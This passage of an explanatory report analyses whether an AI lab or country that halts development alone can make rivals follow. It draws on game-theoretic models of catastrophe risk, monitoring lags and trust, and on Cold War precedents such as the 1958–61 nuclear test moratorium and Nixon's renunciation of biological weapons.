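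Gan divides the hurdle into 0.25 for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard that each lab imposes on the others, and 7.5 for the contest over the prize. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for every lab, only the 0.25 for discounting remains. The contest no longer matters because all three labs arrive together and no lab's odds change, and choosing one rule for all of them already accounts for the hazard they impose on each other. The best common rule for the labs puts 0.06 per cent of compute into research. The period then takes 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe drops to 6 per cent.

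If all three labs were racing at full speed and each accepted one more month of delay, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 per cent. A lab that delayed alone would achieve roughly a third of that reduction and lose ground to both rivals.

The contest's contribution is large partly because Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their compute into research, and then makes the contest just strong enough to explain that share. The racing hurdle also depends heavily on the level of danger. When Gan refits the model to a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the hurdle is only 1.7 per cent a month, though that is still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule.

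When one lab holds back, its rivals become more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But with several labs in the race, they also gain more from each extra month of lead, which is a reason to speed up. Let Π be the prize and *B* what a lab is worth without it. For small amounts of restraint, Gan finds that rivals slow down if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of labs, and speed up if it is smaller. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than 3 times *B*, and with four, more than 8 times.

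Gan's main scenario has three labs and a prize of exactly 3 times *B*, so rivals do not respond to a small slowdown at all. They do respond to a large one, as these results show:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe, one lab restrained | Catastrophe, common rule at the same share | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
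| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, one lab nearly stops, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points. A common rule at the same research share would have cut it by 69 points. Most of the 18 points come from the lab's own restraint, because the probability would have fallen to about 61 per cent even if its rivals had continued at full speed.

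Gan's payoff formula also gives a rough estimate of how much the lab loses by this restraint. The rivals finish after about 20 months and the restrained lab after 69, so its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 per cent. But its expected payoff falls by only about a fifth, because the lab is now more likely to survive and keep *B*. By the same division as in case A, a lab that valued the harm to everyone else at more than roughly 0.6 times *B* would prefer stopping alone to racing at full speed. This threshold is low for a lab with any concern for the public, because the assumed danger is so high.

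One lab's restraint achieves this much only because Gan assigns each lab's systems a third of the industry's hazard. Gan chose this rule to isolate the effects of competition, not to estimate physical risk. If the danger came only from the most advanced system, a lab with two equal rivals could reduce it only by persuading them to slow down.

### A leading country and its follower

A leader that stops has a limited time before its rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months ahead of the other. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up what the leader has already worked out. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead.

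Catching up takes that long because diffusion slows as the gap closes and leaves less to copy. If *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts, and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u* times the lead. This is twice the lead when *u* is about 3.9, and about equal to the lead when *u* is close to zero. A follower that had as much compute as the leader and copied nothing would catch up in 4.4 months.

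The 12 months are an assumption. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged in 2026 that the leading country was four to eight months ahead and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Gan fitted the follower's rate of diffusion to these judgments. The model can be used to work out what the judgments imply, but it is not evidence that they are right.

Instead of halting completely, the leader in this scenario can stay ahead indefinitely by putting about 0.86 per cent of its compute into research. But the common rule of 0.06 per cent that suited three labs with no foreign rival would let the follower overtake after about 14 months. So even a government that could bind all of its own labs would have to choose a faster pace than it would if its country had no foreign rival.

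In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) also compares ways for the leader to slow down while the follower keeps racing. Under a risk ceiling, the leader slows just enough to keep each month's hazard within a set limit. With a model lag, the leader's researchers use an AI model that is several months old. Gan traces both rules to proposals by the AI Futures Project, which suggested a ceiling of 1 per cent a month for each company and a lag of nine months.

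The results depend on whether the danger ends in both countries when the first one finishes the takeoff period. In Gan's main version, it does, perhaps because the winner uses its system to stop the other country. In the alternative, each country's systems remain dangerous until that country finishes the period itself.

| Leader's policy while the follower races | Catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Catastrophe if both countries must finish |
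|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, freed compute to safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute to research and 25% to safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Model lag | 87% | 97% |

If we ignored the follower, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to 65 under the ceiling and 68 under the lag. With the follower racing, it rises from 80 per cent to 97 under the ceiling and 87 under the lag. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when its systems are most capable and the monthly danger is highest. The follower catches up during that time, so two very dangerous programs run at once. Under the ceiling, the follower's systems account for 47 percentage points of the total probability, compared with 13 in a full-speed race.

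The pause with safety research does far better. The leader's systems account for 67 of the 80 points in a full-speed race, so its own restraint affects most of the danger. If the follower also paused for those 12 months, the probability would fall only from 29 to 27 per cent. A mutual pause helps more because it can last longer, and Gan puts the probability at 7 per cent for a 24-month pause. The same paper also models how two countries could sustain such a pause. But a leader that pauses alone for 12 months uses up its whole lead, so it has no margin if the estimate of its rival's speed is wrong.

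Nearly all of this disappears if both countries must finish. The pause then leaves a 94 per cent probability of catastrophe, and the ceiling and the lag no longer make matters worse. A government considering a pause would therefore want to know whether finishing first would allow it to make its rival's systems safe, but it cannot learn this from a model.

All three of Gan's papers are preprints from November 2026 that have not been peer reviewed. The 75 per cent probability and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan presents the results as illustrations of a scenario. The biggest unknown may be how much a month of research improves safety. In the main scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the hazard of every later model by about 64 per cent, but Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured this. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing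 down would only prolong the exposure, and under Gan's models the best choice would be to hurry.

### Should the follower stop first?

A leader that stops risks losing its lead, but a follower that expects to lose anyway may have little to give up. The forum post *Pause from behind losing heroically* therefore concludes that the follower should be the one to pause, and that it should prove to the leader that it has done so. In the post's simplified race, whoever finishes first either gains control of the world or loses control of its AI, which then kills everyone. A pause by the leader makes loss of control less likely. A follower that is going to lose anyway is better off losing to a leader that has time to be careful.

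The argument requires four things to be true of the follower:

- It cannot catch up while both sides keep their present speeds.
- The leader will not slow down out of caution by enough to let it overtake.
- It would rather survive under the leader than see an AI take over.
- There is no worthwhile second prize, because whoever first reaches some level of capability controls everything.

If the follower pauses, the leader has reason to pause too, provided that it would find out about any restart, could resume in time to stay ahead, and could not be overtaken during the pause because of a new technique. The follower does not need to be sure that the leader will respond. If the leader would respond by pausing with probability *p*, and its pause would lower the risk by *X* percentage points, the follower's pause lowers the risk by *p* × *X* percentage points.

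The first condition matters most, and even a small chance of winning violates it. Suppose the winner gets 80 and the loser 20, as in the two-lab example, and the probability of disaster is 0.4. The follower thinks there is an even chance that the leader will respond to its pause by pausing too, which would reduce the probability of disaster to 0.2. Pausing therefore gives the follower a 0.7 chance of avoiding disaster and is worth 20 × 0.7 = 14. If the follower has a probability *w* of winning, racing is worth 0.6 × (20 + 60*w*), which is more than 14 once *w* is above about 6 per cent. In the "Subversion" case of Roussel and colleagues, a 12 per cent chance of winning was enough to keep the follower racing.

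The follower's pause also achieves little if the leader ignores it. In Gan's two-country scenario, a follower that stopped at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe only from 80 to 75 per cent, because the leader would continue at full speed. Almost all of the benefit would have to come from the leader's response. The follower should therefore make its pause easy to check, since a leader that cannot see the pause has no reason to react to it.

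Creating the conditions on purpose would be dangerous. As the post acknowledges, the leader can, by racing harder, make it more certain that the follower will lose, but this adds to the danger if the follower then refuses to stop. In May 2026 the post's author added that they mostly no longer agreed with the argument, because progress might not be smooth enough for events to unfold this way and a short pause would probably not be enough to make the leader's system safe.

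### What the restrained party gains and gives up

A party that stops alone keeps its own systems from adding to the danger and gains time for safety work. In Gan's two-country table, how the leader used the pause mattered more than the pause itself. A 12-month pause lowered the probability of catastrophe by 9 percentage points when all the compute went to customers and by 51 when the freed compute went to safety research. A lab that wanted credit for a pause would therefore have to show what its researchers did during it.

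The delay may also have a smaller downside than it seems to, because a lab's compute keeps growing. If compute quadruples in a year, as Gan assumes, a lab that starts a year late can follow its original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. But a lab that resumed at full effort would advance faster than it would have a year earlier, which would cancel some of the delay.

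Restraint can also show rivals that they could pause without losing much, for example if a lab stops for six months and keeps its customers and most of its staff. Brandt finds that this kind of signal can reverse Hoel's result when countries face similar costs of cutting emissions and one of them has privately learned that these costs are low. A cut large enough to prove this can persuade the others to cut more. Brandt (2013) gets a similar result when the cut is a credible sign that pollution does more damage than people thought. However, Brandt warned in 2003 that the country most likely to go first is the one that expects the strongest response from others, so it will often be disappointed.

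Apart from the prize, a lab that falls behind mainly loses influence. It has less say over industry standards, and governments may stop asking for its advice. It may also lose access to the most capable systems, which safety researchers most need to study. A reply to the essay *AI pause will likely backfire* objects more broadly that a halt by a single company or country is not credible without assurances and probably does little about the wider race.

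Stopping can make a disaster more likely if the party that stops is the more careful one. Suppose two equally matched labs are racing and only the winner's system is dangerous. If the probability of disaster is 20 per cent when the careful lab wins and 40 per cent when its rival wins, the overall probability is 30 per cent while both race and rises to 40 per cent if the careful lab drops out. Many safety-minded developers give this as their reason for staying in the race, and in these circumstances they would be right. But every lab can believe that it is the careful one, and the calculation changes if racing makes both labs less careful. If the rival would become careful enough without a competitor to bring the risk from its system below 30 per cent, the careful lab would make disaster less likely by leaving.

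## Judging whether stopping first will make rivals stop

A party that stops alone achieves much more if its rival sees the stop and then prefers to stop too. A version of the two-lab example in which the labs choose in turn, instead of at the same time, shows when this happens.

Suppose the first lab chooses in public and cannot reverse its choice. In case B, the second lab does best to copy it, so the first lab gets 50 if it stops and 20 if it races. It can therefore escape the race without any agreement. In case A, the second lab races either way, so the first lab gets 16 if it stops and 30 if it races, and it races too.

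In the game of chicken, with *p* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.7, the lab that moves first does best by racing. If it visibly commits to full speed, the second lab's best reply is to hold back, which gives it a payoff of 16 instead of 15, and the first lab gets 64.

When the labs move in turn, the first also needs less confidence in its rival before stopping. If the labs in case B choose simultaneously, each has to be more than 80 per cent confident that the other will stop. Suppose instead that the second lab has probability *v* of noticing that the first has stopped, and that it stops if it notices and keeps racing if it doesn't. Stopping is then worth 50*v* + 12(1 − *v*) to the first lab and racing is worth 20, so stopping is the better choice once *v* is above about 21 per cent. The same threshold applies if the second lab is sure to notice but may be determined to race anyway, with *v* now the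 probability that it stops. The threshold is lower than in the simultaneous case because the first lab can no longer hope to get 48 by racing while its rival stops.

The example treats the race as a single choice, but real labs can decide every month whether to continue. A lab that stops later gains better technology in the meantime, so even a lab that wants the race to end may prefer to stop second.

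### How far two firms will go

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this kind of race between two firms. It opens with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

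Fudenberg and Koh think this suggests that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But the remarks don't show which game the firms are in, because a lab in case A also prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. It would be more informative to know whether Hassabis would still want to pause after his competitors had stopped.

In the model, both firms improve their technology at the same constant speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. It still earns money from what it has built, but it earns less as its rival pulls ahead. While either firm is developing, the risk of a disaster depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and the risk is zero once both have stopped. The firms care only about their own profits, so any concern for other people would make them more willing to stop.

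Once its rival has stopped, a firm weighs the lasting increase in profits from another month of development against the chance that a disaster will destroy those profits. It continues if the month would add 5 per cent to profits and carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster, and stops if the two figures are reversed. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the gain shrinks relative to the hazard as the firm moves ahead, so once stopping is the better choice, it remains so.

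This gives the race a ceiling, which is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had just stopped at the same level. Suppose both firms reach the ceiling and one of them stops. The other sees this immediately and, as the only firm still in the race, stops too. The first firm therefore loses nothing by stopping first. Continuing would have left it worse off even if its rival had stayed at the ceiling, so no equilibrium takes the technology past that level. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows that all the others will see it and follow.

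In the model, the last firm to stop also has a floor. It goes at least as far as it would have if its rival had never started. A rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain from a firm's own progress, so the last firm has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

### A contest for market share

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms compete for shares of a prize. If their technology levels are *x*₁ and *x*₂, the first firm's share is e^(γ*x*₁) / (e^(γ*x*₁) + e^(γ*x*₂)), so γ measures how much a lead matters. The prize grows with the firm's own technology at rate β. The hazard is 0.2 × e^(0.4*x*), where *x* is the higher of the two levels.

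With β at 0.3 and γ at 1, a firm that is level with its rival gains at a rate of 0.3 from a larger prize and 0.5 from a larger share, or 0.8 in total. The hazard reaches 0.8 when *x* is ln(0.8 / 0.2) / 0.4, so the ceiling is about 3.5. If the rival is stuck at zero, the firm's gain from a larger share shrinks as the firm takes over the market. Its total rate of gain falls to the hazard, about 0.43, when *x* is about 1.9, which is the floor.

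Stopping at the ceiling carries a 78 per cent probability of disaster, because the hazard adds up to 1.5 by then and the probability is 1 − e^(−1.5). The table compares this with earlier stops, using the example's formulas and a discount rate of 0.1. It scales expected profits so that each firm gets 100 if both stop at the ceiling.

| What the firms do | Highest level reached | Probability of disaster | Profit of first to stop | Profit of the other |
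|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop at 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% | 145 | 145 |
| One stops at 1.0, the other when it prefers | 2.3 | 54% | 51 | 195 |
| Both stop at the ceiling | 3.5 | 78% | 100 | 100 |

If the firms could bind themselves to stop at the same level, they would choose about 1.0. Their shares stay equal when they advance together, so each gains only 0.3 from further progress, and the hazard reaches 0.3 at about that level. But if one firm stopped at 1.0 on its own, the other would not stop there, because it gets 195 by continuing and only 145 by stopping. This puts the firms in much the same position as the labs in case A. At the ceiling, however, a firm does best to stop if its rival has stopped, as in case B.

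The same race can therefore begin as a prisoner's dilemma and become a stag hunt as the danger grows. One firm can end the race immediately by stopping, but only after that change. In this example, a disaster has probably already happened by then, whereas a binding joint commitment could have stopped the race at a much lower level.

One firm stopping early still does some good. If a firm stops at 1.0, its rival moves ahead, gains less and less from its lead, and stops at 2.3 instead of 3.5. This lowers the probability of disaster from 78 to 54 per cent, but the first firm loses about half its expected profit. A firm that cared enough about harm to others might accept that loss.

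A firm that cares only about profit would wait. When Fudenberg and Koh designate one firm to stop first, it continues to the ceiling unless γ is above about 1.8. Above that value, it stops earlier and its rival continues for a while, but both stop below the ceiling.

If the hazard doesn't grow with the technology, there may be no ceiling. Suppose the hazard stays at 0.25. A firm level with its rival always gains 0.8 from further progress, and even a firm with nearly the whole market gains 0.3. A firm would therefore continue forever even if its rival stopped, so stopping first would achieve nothing. Disaster would be certain eventually, but for the firm, growing profits in the meantime would outweigh the danger.

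Stopping first can still be useful when the ceiling is infinite. If the hazard stayed at 0.5, a firm whose rival had stopped would continue only until that rival's share fell to a fifth. A firm considering stopping first therefore needs to consider how much its rival would still gain from continuing once it was alone and ahead.

### When rivals learn of a stop late

So far, the second firm has learned immediately when the first one stops. Fudenberg and Koh next add a monitoring lag of random length. During the lag, the firm that stopped loses business to its rival, which is still advancing, and the danger continues. A rival that has heard nothing cannot tell whether the other firm is still racing or has stopped and the news has not arrived yet.

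One example is a race in which the hazard is constant. If the model's unit of time is a year, two racing firms have a 63 per cent chance of disaster in the first year. The danger outweighs the gain from development from the outset, so both firms would stop immediately if each could see the other stop.

Two firms that stop together can each expect the equivalent of 10 years of current profit, while two that race forever can each expect 1.18 years' worth. A firm that stops without its rival ever finding out can expect 0.74. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile only if the rival is likely enough to find out before a disaster. With these numbers, the average time it takes the rival to find out has to be less than 15 years. If it is longer, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria, and racing forever makes disaster certain.

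The limit is as long as 15 years because the firms gain so much by stopping that even a 1 in 16 chance of the rival hearing of the stop before a disaster is enough. Less patient firms need faster news, and the limit drops to 3 years if they discount future profits at 50 per cent a year instead of 10.

When news travels fast, there is a different problem, because each firm wants the other to stop first. If news takes a month to arrive on average, the firm that stops first can expect about 9.1 years of profit. Its rival, which keeps improving its technology until it hears the news, can expect about 9.6. Economists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give up even though waiting hurts both.

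Stopping second is worth only about 0.5 years of profit more than stopping first, while each month in which both firms continue costs each of them about 0.6 years of profit, so it makes little sense to hold out for much longer than a month. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that if news travels fast enough, every equilibrium ends the race, and the expected overshoot past the ceiling is of the same order as the average monitoring lag.

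A delay "of the same order" can still be long. If the average lag in this example is one week, the formula guarantees only that the expected overshoot is less than about 22 weeks. The actual delay may be much shorter, but a 22-week delay would carry a 34 per cent chance of disaster.

### When a rival might never stop

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop, no matter what it saw. The rival's managers might not believe in the danger, for example, or might be determined to win regardless of the consequences. Fudenberg and Koh model this by giving each firm some probability of being a "crazy type" that races forever. We call the others willing firms.

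One willing firm can stop first and hope that the other follows, or both can stop on an agreed date. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the same example. The percentages are a firm's confidence that its rival is willing.

| Average monitoring lag | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Below 7% | 7–30% | Above 30% |
| 2 years | Below 9% | 9–17% | Above 17% |
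| 1 year | Below 11% | None | Above 11% |
| 1 month | Below 5% | None | Above 5% |

With low trust, both firms race forever in every equilibrium. With medium trust, willing firms stop together immediately in one equilibrium, and nobody ever stops in another. With high trust, a firm would rather stop first than let the race go on forever, so two willing firms are less likely to race until disaster.

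These thresholds are low because, in the example, racing is disastrous and stopping is very profitable. They are not estimates of how much trust real AI companies need. Faster monitoring can move firms from medium trust to low trust before it moves them to high trust, which is a more useful result than the thresholds.

Two firms have agreed on a date to stop, but each sees only an 8 per cent chance that the other will. Each can stop on that date or continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. With a four-year lag, waiting for proof costs a firm 5.9 years of profit if its rival has stopped, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.47 years of profit. Stopping costs a firm 0.44 years of profit if its rival never stops, and the chance of that is 92 per cent, so the expected cost of stopping is 0.40 years. Because waiting has the higher expected cost, both firms keep to the date.

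With a two-year lag, waiting for proof costs only 4.5 years of profit, so an 8 per cent chance of that loss has an expected cost of 0.36 years. This is less than 0.40, so each firm waits for the other. The agreement collapses, and neither firm is confident enough to stop first, so they race forever.

With a one-month lag, waiting for proof is cheaper still, but stopping first becomes worth the risk. If the rival is willing, it will follow soon, and the firm that stopped first gains 7.9 years of profit compared with racing forever. An 8 per cent chance of that gain is worth 0.63 years of profit, more than the 0.40 years the firm risks. The firms are now in the high-trust region, even though their confidence in each other has not changed.

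Faster monitoring thus helps a firm that stops first because its rival follows sooner, but it makes an agreed date harder to keep because each firm loses little by waiting to see whether the other stops. With a one-month lag, a firm would stop on the agreed date only if it were at least about 52 per cent confident that its rival would too. Less confident firms would do better to agree which of them goes first.

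*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes how developers who learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they find they are close. This result is about knowing how advanced rivals are, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's is about knowing whether they have stopped. A monitoring system that revealed rivals' capabilities as well as whether they had stopped could have both effects.

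Disaster can also be likely even when trust is high. With a one-month lag and 50 per cent confidence, the probability that two willing firms race forever is at most 0.3 per cent. But if each firm has a 50 per cent chance of being willing, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one of them is not. That firm never stops, so disaster is certain in the end. Good monitoring can keep willing firms from racing out of mutual suspicion, but it cannot stop a firm that would race anyway.

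### What has to be true for the ceiling to hold

The ceiling depends on both firms knowing how large the hazard is. If both firms in the contest for market share believed the hazard was half its true size, they would stop at 5.2 instead of 3.5, and the probability of disaster would rise from 78 to 97 per cent. If only one firm made this mistake, it would continue to about 4.4, so the other could not safely stop at 3.5. A firm therefore has to know both how dangerous the technology is and how dangerous its rival thinks it is.

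More rivals make the problem harder. With more than two firms, the argument assumes that every firm sees each stop immediately and is willing to follow. If a firm has four rivals and thinks each is 80 per cent likely to follow, independently of the others, there is only a 41 per cent chance that all four will. The hazard depends on the most advanced firm, so it remains even if only one rival keeps going.

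If each active firm adds to the danger instead, stopping first makes the race safer for whoever remains. In a July 2026 draft, Fudenberg and Koh conjectured that this could embolden rivals to race for longer. In the August version, they prove that the ceiling in this case depends on the hazard from one firm developing alone. If each firm supplied half of the hazard in the contest for market share, the ceiling would be 5.2.

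The model also assumes that the danger ends when development does. This fits accidents caused by new, more capable systems better than it fits the misuse of systems already in use. If the danger persisted after both firms stopped, stopping would prevent only the added danger from further development. A firm whose rival had stopped would then stop only if its gain from further progress was no greater than λ′ / (*r* + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rises with technology, and *r* is the discount rate.

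In the contest for market share, the hazard rises by a factor of e^0.4 with each unit of technology, so this fraction is always below 0.4. A firm that is level with its rival gains 0.8, so the ceiling disappears. A higher hazard would even give firms less reason to stop, because firms in great danger have less future profit to protect. The July draft calls this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that a firm that stops can never restart. Fudenberg and Koh defend it by arguing that rebuilding teams and infrastructure may be very expensive. But a company that announces a pause usually keeps its researchers, computers and existing models, and could resume within days. Governments can also resume a paused weapons program. Because the model assumes that every stop is binding, it shows what a credible stop could achieve but not how to make a real pause credible.

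The argument for the ceiling works backward from the last firm's final decision, but there is no final decision if firms can restart. Fudenberg and Koh noted in July that threats to resume could then keep a race going beyond the ceiling or persuade firms to stop well below it. Their *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) covers firms that can adjust their speed and undo a pause.

A firm could make its stop more believable by dismissing its development teams and selling its chips, but this would leave it exposed if its rival had only paused. Suppose both firms in the contest for market share stopped at 3.5, and later safety research halved the hazard. A rival that had kept its teams would resume development and reach about 4.4. The firm that had dismantled its program could not respond, and its market share would fall from 50 to about 28 per cent.

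## What happened when states restrained themselves first

During the Cold War, several governments tried being the first to stop testing or keeping weapons. None could make the stop permanent, and most could not prove that they had stopped, so their experience covers a situation that the models leave out.

### Osgood's method

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for a state to go first without risking much. He set it out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) and called it GRIT, short for Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes his rules, which are in order:

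1. The state takes bigger risks only as its opponent reciprocates.
2. It varies the steps, which can be cultural, scientific, economic, political or legal as well as military, and takes them in different parts of the world.
3. The opponent cannot predict a step before the state announces it.
4. The state sincerely wants to reduce tension, because allies and enemies will soon notice if it does not.
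5. It announces each step publicly before taking it, presents it as part of a deliberate policy, and invites the opponent to respond in some form.
6. It keeps going for a considerable time, even if the opponent does not respond at once or tension rises elsewhere.

Rules 1 and 6 are compatible if the state keeps taking low-risk steps while it waits for an answer and takes riskier steps only after it gets one.

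The Harvard Crimson (1961) reported that the initiatives Osgood discussed at Harvard that year were peripheral to disarmament. They included giving up some foreign bases and making the American early warning system work in both directions, which would show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

The Belfer Center at Harvard explains that each step is small and reversible so that it does not endanger the country taking it. The two-lab example shows how much this can help. In case B, stopping first risks 8 points to gain 30, so it required a 21 per cent chance that the rival would follow. Suppose the lab can first take a tenth of the step, risking only 0.8 points, and a rival that responds will keep responding to the end. A 3 per cent chance is then enough. The assumption about the rival is the weak point, because a rival may match the steps that require little sacrifice and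 refuse those that require more.

Psychologists tested the method over the next two decades, mostly by having students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent whose moves the experimenters controlled. Svenn Lindskold, who ran many of these experiments, reviewed the research in 1978 and found broad support for Osgood. Players tended to cooperate more with an opponent that announced conciliatory moves and then carried them out. But the students had little at stake and didn't have to answer to generals, voters or allies.

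### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. The timing was convenient for the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests when the United States was about to begin one, according to *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), a study for the American research organization CNA. President Eisenhower complained that the Soviet Union had made its promise "in bold headlines" but reserved the right, in small type, to resume testing if the American series went ahead.

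The American tests went ahead, and Eisenhower added more in case he later decided to stop. Meanwhile, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether they could detect violations of a ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, according to a history by the National Security Archive (2003), which collects declassified American documents. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain did too.

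All three countries then rushed to test before the deadline. The Soviet Union, whose halt had lasted about six months, carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more after the deadline, on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower remarked that the testing had been so intense that there had been "more testing than thinking". He overlooked the two late Soviet tests.

The pause then held for almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. But confidence in it began to fall within months, because data from the last American tests suggested that monitors would miss underground explosions of up to about 20 kilotons instead of five. The United States therefore wanted many inspections on Soviet soil, usually 20 a year in the early 1960s, while the Soviet Union would usually accept about three. According to the National Security Archive, the new data turned out to be misleading, and the Geneva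 scientists had been much less wrong about telling explosions from earthquakes than the data implied.

In April 1961 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union had probably not cheated on the testing moratorium, because getting caught would have done it too much political damage. But the following month Robert Komer, of Kennedy's National Security Council staff, argued that the longer the United States abstained from testing, the greater the risk that secret Soviet tests would put it at a disadvantage. Eisenhower had also approved American experiments in October 1959 with a nuclear yield of less than one pound of TNT, which McDonnell thinks violated at least the spirit of the moratorium.

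By mid-1961 the two countries were in a crisis over Berlin, and each mainly wanted the other to take the blame for ending the pause. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. The United States followed on 15 September with a series of tests put together so hastily that it had little scientific value. The two countries together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

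McDonnell concludes from this and two other cases that rivals cooperate for longer when neither expects to gain on the other, when their leaders think years ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. All three conditions were fairly favorable when the moratorium began, but they did not stay that way. It remains unclear why the Soviet Union proposed the moratorium, since the United States was ahead and a lasting halt to testing would have preserved the American lead.

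### Kennedy's speech and the treaty of 1963

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy said in a speech at American University that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. Within five days he had ordered a halt to strategic bomber production, Clinton St. Quarterly reports, and within ten the two governments had agreed on a hotline. On 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

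This looks like Osgood's method, and *Just GRIT and Bear It*, an article published by the Italian institute IAI, credits the method with Kennedy's success. It is less clear whether Kennedy was following it. The Belfer Center says he knew Osgood's book, but McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he himself had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

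There are good reasons to doubt that Kennedy's speech caused the Soviet response. Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already been exchanging secret messages, and Kennedy announced in the same speech that they had agreed to hold high-level talks in Moscow. The United States had offered a test ban limited to the atmosphere, space and the sea in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Neither side had tested in the atmosphere since the end of 1962, so Kennedy was promising to continue a pause that both sides were already observing. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him a reason to want a treaty that China would refuse to sign.

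Khrushchev, however, had rejected the limited ban out of hand until the late spring of 1963. The speech may well have helped him change his mind, or made it easier to do so in public. That would be a real achievement, but a much smaller one than starting cooperation between governments with no agreement in sight. The step was also less unilateral than it seemed because, according to Russia Matters, the two sides consulted informally before announcing each of that year's initiatives, though they neither negotiated the details nor verified what followed.

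By autumn the exchange had stalled, partly because of its success. In *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni found that the Soviet Union had started to offer initiatives of its own. The American government then had to reciprocate or be seen as spoiling the mood, while West Germany was objecting and an election year was approaching. Leaders can use Osgood's rules to start such an exchange, but not to control where it leads.

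The treaty also left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. These became routine and helped both superpowers keep developing weapons. China and France did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. Still, the treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three states that signed it, which eliminated most of the fallout.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without requiring other countries to do the same. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and kept only defensive research.

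Historians disagree about how much the United States gave up by renouncing biological weapons. One explanation, already current in the 1970s, is that the armed forces could not rely on weapons that worked slowly and depended on the weather. But Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that secret American field trials had shown the weapons could kill on a huge scale. A more plausible explanation, it argues, is that American planners feared poor countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb" to offset the American nuclear arsenal. Under either explanation, a country with thousands of nuclear weapons had little to lose by going without biological ones, and would gain if other countries thought them not worth having. For the United States, the choice resembled case C, in which restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does.

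In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but had no inspection system. Soon afterward the Soviet Union secretly began expanding its own program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit that the program had existed until 1992.

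The Soviet scientists could not verify that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet program who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement. They assumed the Americans had only hidden their work better. Destroying a stockpile could not dispel that suspicion, because the laboratories, equipment and skills needed for vaccines can also be used for weapons.

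### Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that he promised to continue the halt past the end of the year if the United States also refrained from testing. The United States kept testing, but Gorbachev extended the halt anyway.

In December he offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union if the United States joined the halt. The offer had more effect than the halt itself. Time reported that the Reagan administration "suddenly" began to listen, and Reagan, who had flatly refused to discuss a test ban, proposed that experts from both sides meet to talk about verification.

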